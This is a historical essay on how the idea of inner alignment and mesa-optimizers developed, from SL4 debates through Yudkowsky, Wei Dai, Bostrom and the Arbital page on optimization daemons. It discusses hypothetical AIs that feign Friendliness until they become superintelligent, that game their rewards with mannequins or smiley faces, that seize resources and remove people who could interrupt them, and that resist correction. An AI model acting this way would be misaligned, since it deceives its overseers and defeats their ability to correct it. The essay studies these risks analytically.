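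This is nearly the opposite of the later worry. Selecting for winning produces a machine whose goal is to win, so its goal matches the selection objective. The problem is that the objective leaves out everything else people care about. Yudkowsky knew that selection had not matched human goals to its objective so neatly. In a footnote about his own career, he remarked that evolution "would much rather" he had tried to start a dot-com. But he did not use the human case to predict an evolved AI's goals. He may have been right to treat the two cases differently, since a chess program can detect when it has won, while an animal cannot observe its own inclusive fitness.

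He came closer to the later idea when he considered breeding AIs to be Friendly. He wrote that the breeders would have to test an AI in different contexts to keep its subgoals subordinate to the larger goals they serve. He doubted that any self-contained test could offer contexts as varied as the real world, so he expected that blind evolution would always eventually erase the AI's sensitivity to those larger goals. In this case, the breeders reward the right thing but still get an AI with the wrong goal because their tests are too narrow. This is an inner alignment problem in the wide sense, and much the same thing happened to the CoinRun agent.

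Yudkowsky thought it could be avoided. If the AIs were Friendly at the start, they could screen one another for harmful mutations. A "deadly failure" would have to get past the screening, alter an AI's goals without that AI or the others detecting the change, and help the AI reproduce. He considered it "unlikely verging on the absurd" that such failures would build up into a catastrophe. He pointed out that nobody opposed the evolution that produced humans, whereas these AIs would begin with good goals and know their own source code. Neither condition holds for a neural network that starts from random numbers.

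Yudkowsky's main advice was not to use evolution at all. He feared that other projects would, and that they might have ten times the funding and hardware of their nearest equals, because evolution can turn raw computing power into intelligence without its users fully understanding how. Gradient descent, a different method that later produced the leading AI systems, can do the same. In 2001 Yudkowsky could put the worry aside by recommending another way to build AI, but that option largely disappeared once the industry settled on training. This gives a reason for the change of emphasis other than a wish to keep AI risk high.

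He also expected that if a mature AI's Friendliness failed, the AI would realise it was now at odds with its programmers and pretend to be Friendly until it became superintelligent. He proposed a "flight recorder" that would log every input with exact timing, so that investigators could reconstruct any past state of the AI and look for the moment when it decided to conceal its intentions. The scenario anticipates later stories about deceptive AI, but it describes what an AI would do after its goals had changed, and he did not trace the change to training.

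### Hibbard's proposal and the mannequins

In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, attacked the institute's (SIAI's) approach on SL4. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected that the approach left crucial terms undefined and ignored the need for government regulation. He argued that corporations and governments would build the most powerful AIs and give them values that served profit or military power.

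Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, admitted that his theory was incomplete but thought Hibbard was worried about the wrong thing. He thought the danger came from people who would destroy the world by accident, because the AI "would not hear what they thought they had said". He argued that anyone who knew how "to give an AI any set of values" would also know how to give it values that represented humanity fairly. He thought it was not that hard to find a fair way of choosing the values, but very hard to find a design that worked.

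Sixteen years before the 2019 paper, Yudkowsky said that the hard part was getting values into an AI at all. This is relevant to Barnett's dispute with MIRI about what its researchers used to find hard. The remark could refer to outer alignment, inner alignment or both, but in the same message he said that the scary part was someone getting the definitions wrong, so outer alignment was probably at least a large part of what he meant.

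Hibbard replied that an AI should be made safe through its values, and that its learning and reasoning only had to be accurate and efficient. Later that month, Hibbard added that nobody could trace or predict an AI's detailed thoughts, but that one could predict in general that "it will try to satisfy its reinforcement values". If that prediction were reliable, there would be no inner alignment problem.

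Yudkowsky had challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation that a government could enforce, and on 29 May Hibbard offered a draft. It would require any learning machine above a certain speed, perhaps 10^15 operations per second, to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value. Experts on human behaviour would train an algorithm to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, which would then supply the AI's reward.

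Yudkowsky replied the same day, and Hibbard quoted the reply in his next message. Yudkowsky wrote that a euphoria drug would satisfy such a system, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He added that the system would appear to work as long as it was physically unable to replace humans with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight.

Hibbard thought this described a stimulus-response loop, not an intelligent mind. An intelligent mind, he argued, uses a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions. It would learn to associate human happiness with things like family life, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and would try to promote them. He wrote that a baby at first loves its mother for simple things like warmth and milk, but as it learns, it connects these to a much richer set of values about her. He added that he valued the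 sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

The mannequin story is mainly about outer alignment. The designers want people to be happy, but they reward the AI for whatever the recognition algorithm classes as happiness. Mannequins score well, so an AI that fills the world with them is pursuing the reward its designers specified. The long period of apparent good behaviour doesn't change this, because an AI with a badly chosen reward and an AI that acquired the wrong goal in training have the same reason to wait until they are strong enough to act on their goals.

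The story also involves a failure of learning, in the recognition algorithm, which is itself a trained system. If it counts a mannequin as a happy person even though the experts labelled every example correctly, it has learned a stand-in for happiness that worked on the examples. More varied examples might fix this. But the AI receives the algorithm's output as its reward, so for the AI the mistake is part of the objective. Yudkowsky did not suggest that the AI itself would end up with a goal other than its reward.

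Hibbard's reply comes closer to that possibility, though he saw it as good news. If the AI only wants its reward, a better model of the world will make things worse, because the AI will learn that mannequins are an easier source of reward than contented families. The reply works only if the AI comes to care about people themselves, as Hibbard cared about his wife and not just the sound of her voice. Its learned goal would then differ from its reward, and his earlier prediction that an AI will try to satisfy its reinforcement values would be false. His example does show that a learner can come to care about what lies behind a signal, but his only stated reason for expecting this of AIs in general was that any truly intelligent one would elaborate its simple values in this way. The two men argued about it again in 2006, this time over tiny molecular smiley faces, as Yudkowsky recounts in *Magical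 Categories*.

### "'friendly' humans?"

On 31 December 2003, Wei Dai posted a short message to SL4 with the subject line "'friendly' humans?". *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment* (Wei Dai, 2026) reprints the message with that date, and *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* gives the same date. The timeline also lists an SL4 thread he started in May 2002, titled "supergoal stability".

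Wei Dai began by asking, "Why are we not faithful servants of our genes?" Whole societies had fallen below replacement fertility at a time of unprecedented wealth. He described genes as engineers who had built human brains in the hope that humans would stay friendly to them, and who had apparently failed. He asked whether people trying to build a friendly intelligence greater than their own could learn anything from this failure.

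In his account, genes had two ways to keep humans loyal. They gave humans hardwired desires, and they hosted a system of mutually supporting philosophies, learned in childhood, that defined and justified friendliness toward genes.

Both had broken down. People could easily bypass the desires once they had technology such as birth control. The best philosophy evolution had produced in hundreds of thousands of years was belief in a God who wants humans to be fertile, which he assumed his readers found silly. He blamed memes, ideas and practices that spread from mind to mind much as genes spread from body to body. Some memes help genes, but others are parasites on the people who carry them. Advances in communication, starting with the printing press, had let the parasitic memes evolve too fast for genes and the memes that helped them to keep up.

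He thought this "doesn't bode well" for people trying to build a friendly superintelligence, which could easily get around any desires or constraints they hardwired into it. It might also find their reasons for being friendly to humans as silly as he and his readers found the command to fill the earth.

But he ended with some grounds for optimism. Unlike humans, a superintelligence would not have to depend on memes, so its makers could try to keep it free of them, for example by building only one superintelligence. If there were several, people could try to stop them from communicating, especially about philosophy. If a single one contained several internal agents, its makers could try to make the channels between them unsuitable for transmitting memes.

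In this message, Wei Dai answered the first two of the four questions more directly than any of the earlier texts. He said that the product of evolution no longer serves its maker, and he drew a lesson from that for AI. His answer to the third question, whether the objective was the right one, contains only part of the later idea. The genes' objective was right from the genes' point of view, so the failure isn't one of specification, but he didn't include the search process in his explanation of what went wrong.

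Wei Dai's explanation of contraception differs from the 2019 account. On the 2019 account, birth control exposed a goal that had differed from fitness all along. Wei Dai described the desire for sex as a safeguard that worked until technology made it easy to get around. Similarly, his superintelligence later bypasses desires and constraints that its makers put in directly. The CoinRun agent's goal, by contrast, came out of training.

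His account differs further from the 2019 one in that memes can persuade a mind to give up a goal it really had, much as another robot talked Dennett's robot out of its mission. The remedies therefore differ too. Keeping an AI away from philosophy might protect it from persuasion, but would not help an agent that had already learned the wrong goal in training. That agent might benefit from more varied training, which would not protect an AI that is open to bad arguments.

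Wei Dai now thinks that Yudkowsky's earlier work probably influenced the message. *Creating Friendly AI* has a section on "philosophical crises", in which an AI discovers something that makes it break with its programmers, such as a deliberate lie or an objective morality. The background to his message was therefore a concern about what an AI might be persuaded of or discover.

Some readers of the reprint questioned whether memes explain falling birth rates. One cited John Calhoun's experiments, in which the fertility of rats and mice fell when they lived in luxury at high densities. After another reader raised doubts about Calhoun's work, the first reader made the weaker claim that crowding alone can bring fertility down to around replacement level. A third reader doubted that this applied to humans, since hunter-gatherers often have less privacy than people in modern cities. If memes are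 not the cause, that would undermine Wei Dai's explanation and his proposal to isolate the AI, but not his more basic point that humans do not reliably serve their genes.

In 2026 Wei Dai wrote that the message had gone mostly unnoticed and that he had largely forgotten it himself. The reference to it on the LessWrong page *Mesa-Optimization* had reminded him, or possibly a podcast he could no longer find. He thought the message had aged well apart from its final, optimistic paragraph. He also wrote that MIRI "probably reinvented" the idea around 2016, which fits the likely date of the Arbital page on optimization daemons. He remembered hearing people discuss inner and outer alignment at a MIRI workshop mostly about decision theory, and thinking, "oh this is new".

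He wrote all of this from memory, more than twenty years after the message and perhaps ten after the workshop, which he didn't date. He may have learned the words "inner" and "outer" later. His surprise is easier to trust, since someone claiming credit for the idea would have little reason to make that up. But it doesn't show that MIRI's researchers reached the idea independently, because Yudkowsky was active on SL4 in 2003 and could have read the message when it appeared.

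## What the evolution comparison was used to argue, 2006 to 2015

Whether or not he had read Wei Dai's message, Yudkowsky was making the comparison with evolution four years later. Several of his essays for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, describe natural selection as an optimizer with one goal that produced organisms with other goals. The comparison can support several conclusions, and Yudkowsky mostly used it to argue for ones other than inner alignment. By 2006 he was already making a separate argument, which does not depend on evolution, that machines can learn the wrong concept from correct examples.

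### Why human values are complicated

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asked why natural selection, which favours only inclusive genetic fitness, did not produce creatures that want only that. Such creatures would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food, and they would give up sweets once sweets did more harm than good. They would have no interest in sex with contraception.

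People sometimes told him that an animal without a drive to eat would starve. He replied that an animal that wants descendants, and knows that starving would prevent them, will eat without any special drive. So these creatures are possible in principle, and he needed a reason why humans are not like them. He found it in the order in which things evolved:

1. For millions of years before any animal could reason about distant consequences, animals learned from rewards. Eating sugary food in autumn leads to stored fat, survival through the winter, mating in spring and offspring in summer. No animal could follow that chain, so genes built brains that find apples tasty. The reward is closely tied to what the animal does and only distantly tied to fitness.
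2. When the brains of human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already had. This was a fairly simple addition to the existing design.
3. An engineer would at that point have thrown out the old rewards and given the planner the single goal of fitness, along with a library of facts about how to achieve it. Evolution cannot redesign a whole system at once, so the old rewards stayed, and one goal became "a thousand shards of desire".

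The second step comes close to the mesa-optimizer of 2019. A search process produces a planner whose goals are stand-ins that were easier to build in than the real objective. These stand-ins are also simpler than the intended goal and give feedback more often, two features that, according to Langosco and colleagues, make an agent likely to learn the wrong goal. Tooby and Cosmides had explained why organisms do not pursue fitness, but their adaptation-executer need not plan, whereas the humans in Yudkowsky's account do.

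However, he did not apply this to AI. The only engineer in the essay is there to show what evolution could not do, and avoids the problem by noticing it. A reader could reasonably conclude that goals go wrong when a blind process does the designing, and that people who write an AI's goals by hand need not worry about it. That was roughly Yudkowsky's position in 2001, when he advised against evolving AIs at all. He also suggested that another billion years of selection might turn humans into true fitness maximizers, and he was glad that it had not happened. He wanted to explain why humans have so many separate desires, and he thought it was good that they do.

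If human values are a collection of leftovers from evolution, nobody should expect to sum them up in a sentence. Yudkowsky developed this point later in November 2007, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, with an imaginary, mindless device called the Outcome Pump. It resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, and its user can set different chances of a reset for different outcomes. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1%, the odds of a coin ending up tails become 99 to 1.

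In the story, the user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The user identifies her with a photograph and sets the pump to favour outcomes that put her further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump has a button to press if he regrets a wish, but a falling beam flattens him before he can reach it. The pump's settings also count this as a success. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each new prohibition leaves other ways to get her out that he would hate. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

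This is an argument about outer alignment. The pump does exactly what its settings require, but the settings leave out nearly everything the user cares about. The second example is evolution. Some early biologists expected that selection for small populations would lead animals to restrain their own breeding, but when researchers imposed such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. Here selection met the experimenters' criterion in a way they had not imagined, whereas *Thou Art Godshatter* emphasized that evolution's products do not pursue its criterion.

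The pump is not an AI either, as Yudkowsky stressed in a note added in May 2024. He wrote that the essay was about the complexity of what one would need a superintelligence to want. It does not cover whether a superintelligence given the right goal would acquire that goal.

In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky took the idea that evolution left humans with a messy set of values and applied it to machines. He argued that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality would contain almost nothing of worth, and that leaving out just one value might ruin it. His main example was a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which might find one excellent experience and repeat it forever.

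Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom*, written the same month, argues against a reply an optimist could make, that any successful mind will have boredom because it is useful. He agreed that every agent has to divide its time between trying new things and using the best thing it has found so far, but denied that every agent would need boredom to do this. Evolution may have given people a desire for novelty to make them explore, he wrote, and they now want novelty for its own sake, whether or not it helps them reproduce. He thought most other possible agents would explore only as much as was efficient and then settle on the best option for good.

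In this argument, the difference between fitness and human goals is a premise about where human values came from, and the conclusion is that an AI with a different origin will not share them by default. The argument holds whether the AI lacks boredom because its designers forgot to specify it or because they specified it correctly and training failed to instil it. It therefore makes a failure at either alignment problem equally serious, and does not show which one Yudkowsky expected to cause the trouble.

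### Screwdrivers and taste buds

*Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, an essay published on 11 November 2007, is devoted to the claim that a product need not share its maker's goal. Its title comes from Tooby and Cosmides, and its main example is taste buds.

Yudkowsky illustrated the claim with a Phillips screwdriver, which a designer makes to turn screws. If someone tries it on a flat-head screw, it does not change shape to fit, because the purpose existed only in the designer's mind. The screwdriver may slip and cut the user's hand, and a murderer may buy it as a weapon. Its cause, shape, consequences and meaning to its users are all different, and only the shape is in the screwdriver itself. People who forget this may be surprised when a designed thing fails to do what it was designed for.

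The same distinctions apply to a taste bud, although it has no designer. Its cause is a long series of ancestors who liked sugar, ate it and had children. Its shape is a sensor connected to the brain's reward circuits, which makes its owner want more of what was just eaten but does not acquire food directly. One of its consequences today is that a person plans to get chocolate, gains weight, gets fewer dates and has fewer children, whereas liking sugar helped their ancestors have more.

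The essay answers the first of the four questions, whether a product can have a different goal from its optimizer, as clearly as any text before 2019. The screwdriver example also extends the point from natural selection to deliberate design, which is a step closer to AI. But a screwdriver has no goals that could conflict with its designer's, and Yudkowsky does not use the person who likes chocolate as a warning about machines. *Value is Fragile*, which is about superintelligence, repeats the distinction between executing adaptations and maximizing fitness, but only in a list of things one has to know to see that boredom is not universal.

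### How fast an AI could improve

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how quickly machine intelligence would change the world. Hanson compared the arrival of AI with earlier jumps in population and economic growth, and thought the economy might come to double every month. Yudkowsky thought the change might be far faster than that, and used evolution to explain why in *Optimization and the Singularity* (June 2008).

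He began by defining an optimization process as something that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Nearly every arrangement of a car's parts would be unable to travel, so a process that reliably produces working cars must be optimizing to some degree. By this definition, natural selection and human intelligence are both optimization processes, though he added that neither has fully consistent preferences.

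He then distinguished evolution from its products. A cat is enormously complicated, while the process that made it is little more than mutation, recombination and reproduction. The products get better, but they almost never improve the process itself. Sex and the invention of DNA were exceptions, and biologists divide the history of life around them. Humans have likewise accumulated science and technology without redesigning the brain that produces them.

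An AI that could rewrite its own source code would break this pattern, because every improvement would also improve its ability to make further improvements. Past growth rates would then be a poor guide. Yudkowsky addressed the objection that each further gain might require exponentially more work. He replied that selection had put roughly constant pressure on human ancestors and had not seemed to need exponentially more time for each step. A commenter on the essay countered that programmers have found much faster ways to sort a list than the most naive one, but this does not mean they will keep finding equally large improvements, since there is a best possible method. Yudkowsky described his case as "mere analogic reasoning", good at most for qualitative predictions.

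The essay is about AI, but its argument concerns speed and would be just as strong if every optimizer shared its maker's goal. It does contain parts of the later idea. Yudkowsky remarked that natural selection prefers more efficient replicators while human preferences are more complex, and he called humans "optimized optimizers", which is nearly the definition of a mesa-optimizer. The essay therefore includes both an optimizer that produces another optimizer with different preferences and an AI powerful enough for its preferences to matter a great deal. He had no reason to connect the two, because he and Hanson were arguing about growth.

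He used evolution in the same way in *Surprised by Brains*, where a sceptic and a believer discuss whether the newly evolved human brain could change the world faster than natural selection had. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished both essays. A reader who knew the comparison only from that debate would have formed a view about how suddenly AI might arrive.

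### Tanks, clouds and smiles

Unlike these essays, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006) discusses a machine that people train. It was written as a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, which came out in 2008. The chapter divides failed attempts at Friendly AI into two overlapping kinds: philosophical failures, in which people set out to build the wrong thing, and technical failures, in which what they build does not work the way they think it does.

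Yudkowsky's example of a technical failure was a proposal that Hibbard had published in 2001, an earlier version of the one that led to their argument about mannequins. Both versions would reward an AI according to a trained recogniser of human happiness. Yudkowsky thought that such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. He used a story about tanks to explain how this could happen.

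In the version of the tank story that Yudkowsky later gave in *Magical Categories* (2008), the US Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train the network on half of each set until it labels them all correctly, and it then labels the other half correctly too. When the Pentagon tries the network on its own photographs, the network does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise cloudy weather. Yudkowsky had seen several versions of the story but had never found an original source, and he did not claim it was true.

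Whether or not the story is true, it describes something that can happen. The researchers labelled every photograph correctly and tested the network on examples it had not seen, as careful researchers should. The test did not help because the new examples shared the same coincidence. In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky called this kind of failure especially dangerous because the system will appear to work and then fail when the context changes. He added that if the system is a superhuman AI, by the time its makers discover the failure, they will not be able to alter it without its consent.

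Hibbard saw a draft and objected strongly. He asked whether Yudkowsky was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness, and argued that the tank network had been too primitive for its task. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) complained of "contradictory assumptions" because the AI was supposed to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He noted that even quite simple networks could learn that difference.

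Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard on 12 June 2006 that telling photographs apart is a different ability from deciding which ones belong in the same category. Any program can do the first by checking whether the pixels differ, but the photographs alone do not determine the categories. The researchers might have wanted to detect cloudy days, supplied the same photographs with the same labels, used a slightly different learning algorithm, and found to their dismay that the network had learned to detect tanks. He wrote that a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way if given the same examples. The danger was that an AI might fit its training examples by a different method from its teachers' and then enter "a drastically different context" where the two methods gave different answers.

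Three days later, Hibbard replied that reinforcement learning is a type of problem, not a particular algorithm, so the failure of one kind of network proves little about reinforcement learning in general. He also argued that nearly everyone agrees a molecular smiley face is not a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI would learn to classify things as people do if it were rewarded for doing so.

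To show that reinforcement learning is general, Hibbard gave the example of evolution, in which survival and reproduction reinforce genetic mutations. As evidence that the method is adequate for intelligence, he cited the human brain, which he believed works by reinforcement learning. He did not ask whether evolved creatures want what evolution reinforces. In his message of 12 June, Yudkowsky did not argue against Hibbard that they do not, but seventeen months later he was writing essays on why they do not.

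Hibbard was right that a very intelligent AI would know what people mean by a smile, but this knowledge would not help in his 2001 design, because the AI's reward came from a recogniser that its makers had fixed in advance. The AI might understand that it was being rewarded for the wrong things. Hibbard had given up the fixed recogniser by 2004. In the new version, human expressions of agreement would keep correcting the AI's definition of happiness, and happiness under that definition would reinforce its other behaviour. Yudkowsky thought the same problem now applied to the expressions of agreement, since the AI could build tiny molecular speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!"

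Yudkowsky quantified the argument in *Magical Categories*. An image of 256 by 256 black or white pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. He counted any way of sorting all these images into positive and negative examples as a concept, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts.

For example, an image of two pixels can take only 4 forms, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible concepts for sorting them. If a learner has seen correct labels for three of the four images, two concepts still fit, and they disagree about the fourth image. In general, if there are N possible images and the learner has labels for k of them, 2^(N−k) concepts remain. With real photographs, k is always tiny compared with N.

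Learners generalise anyway because they have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to settle on some concepts rather than others. Yudkowsky said that the concept an AI chooses depends on how it performs induction as well as on its data. So the count proves that correct labels alone cannot guarantee the right concept. It does not show that any particular learner is even likely to choose a wrong one, unless there is some further reason to think that the learner's bias differs from ours.

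He offered such a reason for concepts that depend on human values. People do not decide in advance what counts as a smile, or as killing someone, in every case. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a famous legal dispute. He argued that no number of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could teach an AI whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece had needed to think about such a case.

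The Schiavo case is a problem of specification, and so belongs with outer alignment, because the people who supply the labels have not yet worked out what they want. An AI that learned perfectly from them would still lack the answer. In the tank case, the army knew exactly what it wanted and had labelled its photographs accordingly.

### How close the tank story comes

The tank network closely resembles the CoinRun agent. In each case the training signal is correct, two rules fit it equally well, the system learns the unintended one, and nobody notices until the setting changes. This is a failure of inner alignment in the wide sense of the term. The tank story is also about a machine and a training process, while Yudkowsky's evolution essays either leave AI out or use evolution to reach a different conclusion about AI. The story therefore does better than any of those essays on the second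 and third questions, which are whether the author applies the idea to AI and whether the objective was right.

But a classifier only sorts photographs. It has no goals, so when it gets them wrong it does not resist correction or plan to produce more cloudy days. The agent with goals in Yudkowsky's argument is a second system that receives the classifier's output as its reward, so the classifier's mistake becomes part of the agent's objective, as in the argument about mannequins. The 2006 chapter and the 2008 essay therefore describe a learner that acquires the wrong concept and an agent that pursues the wrong goal, but the error never comes from the agent's own learning.

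His division between philosophical and technical failure has the same limitation as a forerunner of outer and inner alignment. The two divisions sound similar, since philosophical failure concerns what people try to build and technical failure concerns whether they have built it. But he counted Hibbard's AI as a technical failure, while most later writers would say that its reward was wrong, which is a failure of outer alignment.

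In Yudkowsky's evolution essays, humans are agents that plan, unlike the network in the tank story. Natural selection gave them goals that fit its criterion in the ancestral environment but later stopped fitting it. Replacing the tank network with a trained system that plans as humans do gives the inner alignment problem in its strict 2019 sense. Yudkowsky had all of these ideas by the end of 2008 but did not combine them in any of these essays.

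In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that novices imagine the problem of Friendly AI is to coerce an AI into doing what its makers want when it has desires of its own. He thought the real problem was "one of communication", of conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good" that no set of training examples could fully mark out. That is close to the value identification problem, which is part of outer alignment. It can also cover a failure to learn the right category from correct examples, so it does not exclude inner alignment. But someone who believed in 2008 that instilling a known goal was most of the difficulty would probably not have described the problem this way. The remark is some evidence for the weaker form of the charge, that people had the idea early but gave it such importance only later.

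His example in the same essay makes the emphasis clearer. Suppose the AI learns a concept that covers exactly the human facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the AI is weak, it seems to work, because it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it is powerful enough, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles and copies them. The result is a disaster even though the AI learned the concept perfectly, because smiles were the wrong thing to ask for.

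### Understanding without caring, 2013 to 2014

People continued to expect, as Hibbard had, that intelligence would solve the problem. They argued that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to know what its makers meant. Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, answered them in *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (September 2013), which he wrote as a sequel to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*.

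Bensinger imagined programmers who write a seed AI, a fairly simple system that improves itself until it is superintelligent. They have to give the seed a goal at the start, when neither they nor the seed fully understand human values. The superintelligent AI will understand those values very well, but it will still act on its original goal. The programmers might tell the seed to become friendly as soon as it is intelligent enough to know what that means. Bensinger replied that they have to write this instruction in code too, and that nobody inside the machine already knows what they mean by "friendly". They therefore have to solve at least that much of the problem themselves.

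Despite the title, Bensinger's AI does care about the goal in its code. It is indifferent to what the programmers hoped that goal would achieve, so the failure is one of outer alignment. But the argument also rules out an easy solution to both outer and inner alignment, which is to expect the AI to adopt its makers' intentions once it learns them. An AI that acquired the wrong goal in training would have no more reason to do so than an AI whose makers wrote the wrong goal into its code.

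The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI with the goal of making people happy might put electrodes in their brains, even if it knew its programmers hadn't meant this. Its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant, so their intentions matter to it only as a means to that goal.

Bostrom also considered the danger in powerful search processes, which brought him closer to the idea of a base optimizer than Bensinger had come. In one experiment he described, an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without a component that the task seemed to require. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as an aerial to pick up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Like the tank network, it passed the test it was selected for but depended on something nobody had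 thought to vary, in this case a feature of the laboratory.

Bostrom drew a different lesson. Later in the book, he asked whether people could obtain an AI with good values by evolving it, since evolution had already produced human values. He warned that a search may find something that satisfies the formal criterion but not the searchers' unstated expectations. He thought this risk would go away if they could write down a criterion that captured everything they cared about, but that was the problem they had hoped evolution would solve.

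In the later view, an evolved mind can have the wrong goal even when the criterion is perfect, as long as some other goal scored equally well during the search. Bostrom was discussing an artificial process of evolution that produces minds, which is exactly the situation where this could happen, but he attributed the whole risk to the criterion. If inner alignment had been an established part of the case for AI risk in 2014, one would expect to find it in this discussion, in the leading book on the subject.

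In another passage, Bostrom discussed agents arising inside a search. A sophisticated program searching for the solution to a problem may need to plan how to conduct the search, and its plan might begin with acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who could interrupt it. The program then starts to behave as an agent, though its users regarded it as a tool. This agent is an unexpected optimizer inside the machine, but it is still trying to find the solution it was asked for and has no goal of its own.

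In the same year Soares and his colleague Benja Fallenstein set out MIRI's research programme in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, which appeared in a 2017 book as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They used the comparison with evolution to support the argument that understanding what people intend does not by itself make an AI care about it. When people learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, Soares and Fallenstein wrote, they "do not suddenly decide that contraceptives are abhorrent". Likewise, it is not enough for an AI to be able to work out what its operators intended, and they have to build it deliberately to pursue those intentions.

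In 2003, Wei Dai had drawn a lesson for AI from low fertility, in a message that hardly anyone noticed. Soares and Fallenstein made the same comparison in the official research agenda of the organisation most closely associated with the case for AI risk, and drew a lesson about what an AI will care about. They acknowledged that natural selection does not literally intend anything, but argued that people can understand the process that created them without wanting to change their preferences to suit it.

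It is less clear which alignment problem they had in mind. They introduced the passage with a superintelligent system designed to cure cancer, which steals resources and kidnaps people to experiment on. The system is pursuing the goal its operators gave it, but they left something out when they specified that goal. They then discussed value learning as a solution, which is mostly work on outer alignment. In value learning, an AI learns from training data what its operators prefer, much as a program can learn to identify cats in images when nobody can write down a rule for it.

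The example of contraception does not quite fit that context. The cancer system has the wrong goal because its operators described the goal badly, whereas people use contraceptives because selection for fitness produced minds that want other things. No one described fitness to them. Both cases show that learning what one's maker wanted does not make one want it, and Soares and Fallenstein needed only that point. They used an example of inner alignment failure in an argument about specifying goals, without remarking on the difference.

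## Optimization daemons, 2016 to 2017

On Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, Yudkowsky applied the comparison with evolution to optimizers that arise inside other optimizers, a problem it fits better than the specification of goals. Arbital's short page on the problem is titled *Optimization daemons*. Researchers called these inner optimizers "optimization daemons" until 2019, when Hubinger and colleagues objected to the word "daemon" and proposed "mesa-optimizer".

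### What a daemon is

Yudkowsky claims that strong optimization pressure on a dynamic system can turn it into an optimizer, or even an intelligence. His example is natural selection, which was strong enough in one case to produce DNA that specifies a brain able to plan. At first, pursuing these brains' goals also led to reproduction. Then brains began to create and share ideas, and their abilities grew so quickly that their circumstances changed. Pursuing the same goals no longer reliably led to more copies of the DNA.

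In Wei Dai's 2003 message, shared ideas persuaded people to stop serving their genes. In Yudkowsky's account, people's goals need not change, because ideas give them the power to reach those goals in ways that don't help their genes. Yudkowsky's account is much closer to what happened in CoinRun, except that the researchers moved the coin, while humans changed their own surroundings. A sufficiently capable daemon could therefore change its surroundings in ways that make its goals dangerous.

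Yudkowsky proposed calling the new optimizer a "daemon" of the system that produced it, especially if the optimizer is powerful, more powerful than that system, or misaligned with it. In this sense, humans are daemons of natural selection. Neither a daemon nor a mesa-optimizer has the wrong goals by definition.

Yudkowsky's example for AI is an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a human's) that heavily optimizes one of its own internal systems. Suddenly a daemon takes over that wants to maximize something that had previously correlated with the amount of available RAM, the computer's working memory. Yudkowsky did not explain how this would happen. One possible explanation is that more memory helped the internal system do its job while it was weak, so the AGI kept versions that sought some sign of free memory. The daemon would then want the sign itself,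 much as people want sweetness.

He also warned against taking comfort from the human case. Humans turned out more humane than the process that made them, which he thought was wonderful, but he saw no reason to expect the same of an AGI's daemons. He based this view on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal.

Yudkowsky wanted at least one of four conditions to hold wherever anything applies optimization pressure:

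1. The pressure is too weak to create daemons, and people can know this reliably.
2. The thing under optimization is too restricted to contain a daemon, however hard the optimizer pushes. In particular, it cannot express arbitrary programs.
3. The AI understands optimization and the problem of daemons well enough to avoid creating reasoning systems outside itself.
4. The AI creates only subagents that share all its goals and safety properties. If one shutdown button stops the AI, for example, the same button stops its subagents.

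He wrote that all current systems seemed to meet the first condition, except perhaps for the part about knowing. For the second, he gave the example of neural networks with three layers, fewer than a trillion neurons and no recurrent connections, so that signals pass through once without looping back. He wrote that these would "probably not erupt daemons no matter how hard you optimize them", presumably because they have no room for a long chain of reasoning. The example offers little reassurance about today's language models, which have many more layers and take in their own earlier output as they write.

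On the third condition, he warned that if someone adds a rule to exclude a particular type of daemon, the search may find the nearest type that the rule doesn't cover. Prohibitions failed in the same way with the Outcome Pump.

### How close the page comes to inner alignment

Yudkowsky's general definition covers any optimizer, including engineers who train a neural network. But he mainly worried that an existing AGI, when optimizing its own parts or things outside it, might create new optimizers that break "goal alignment with the previous system". Such an AGI may have good goals until a daemon displaces it.

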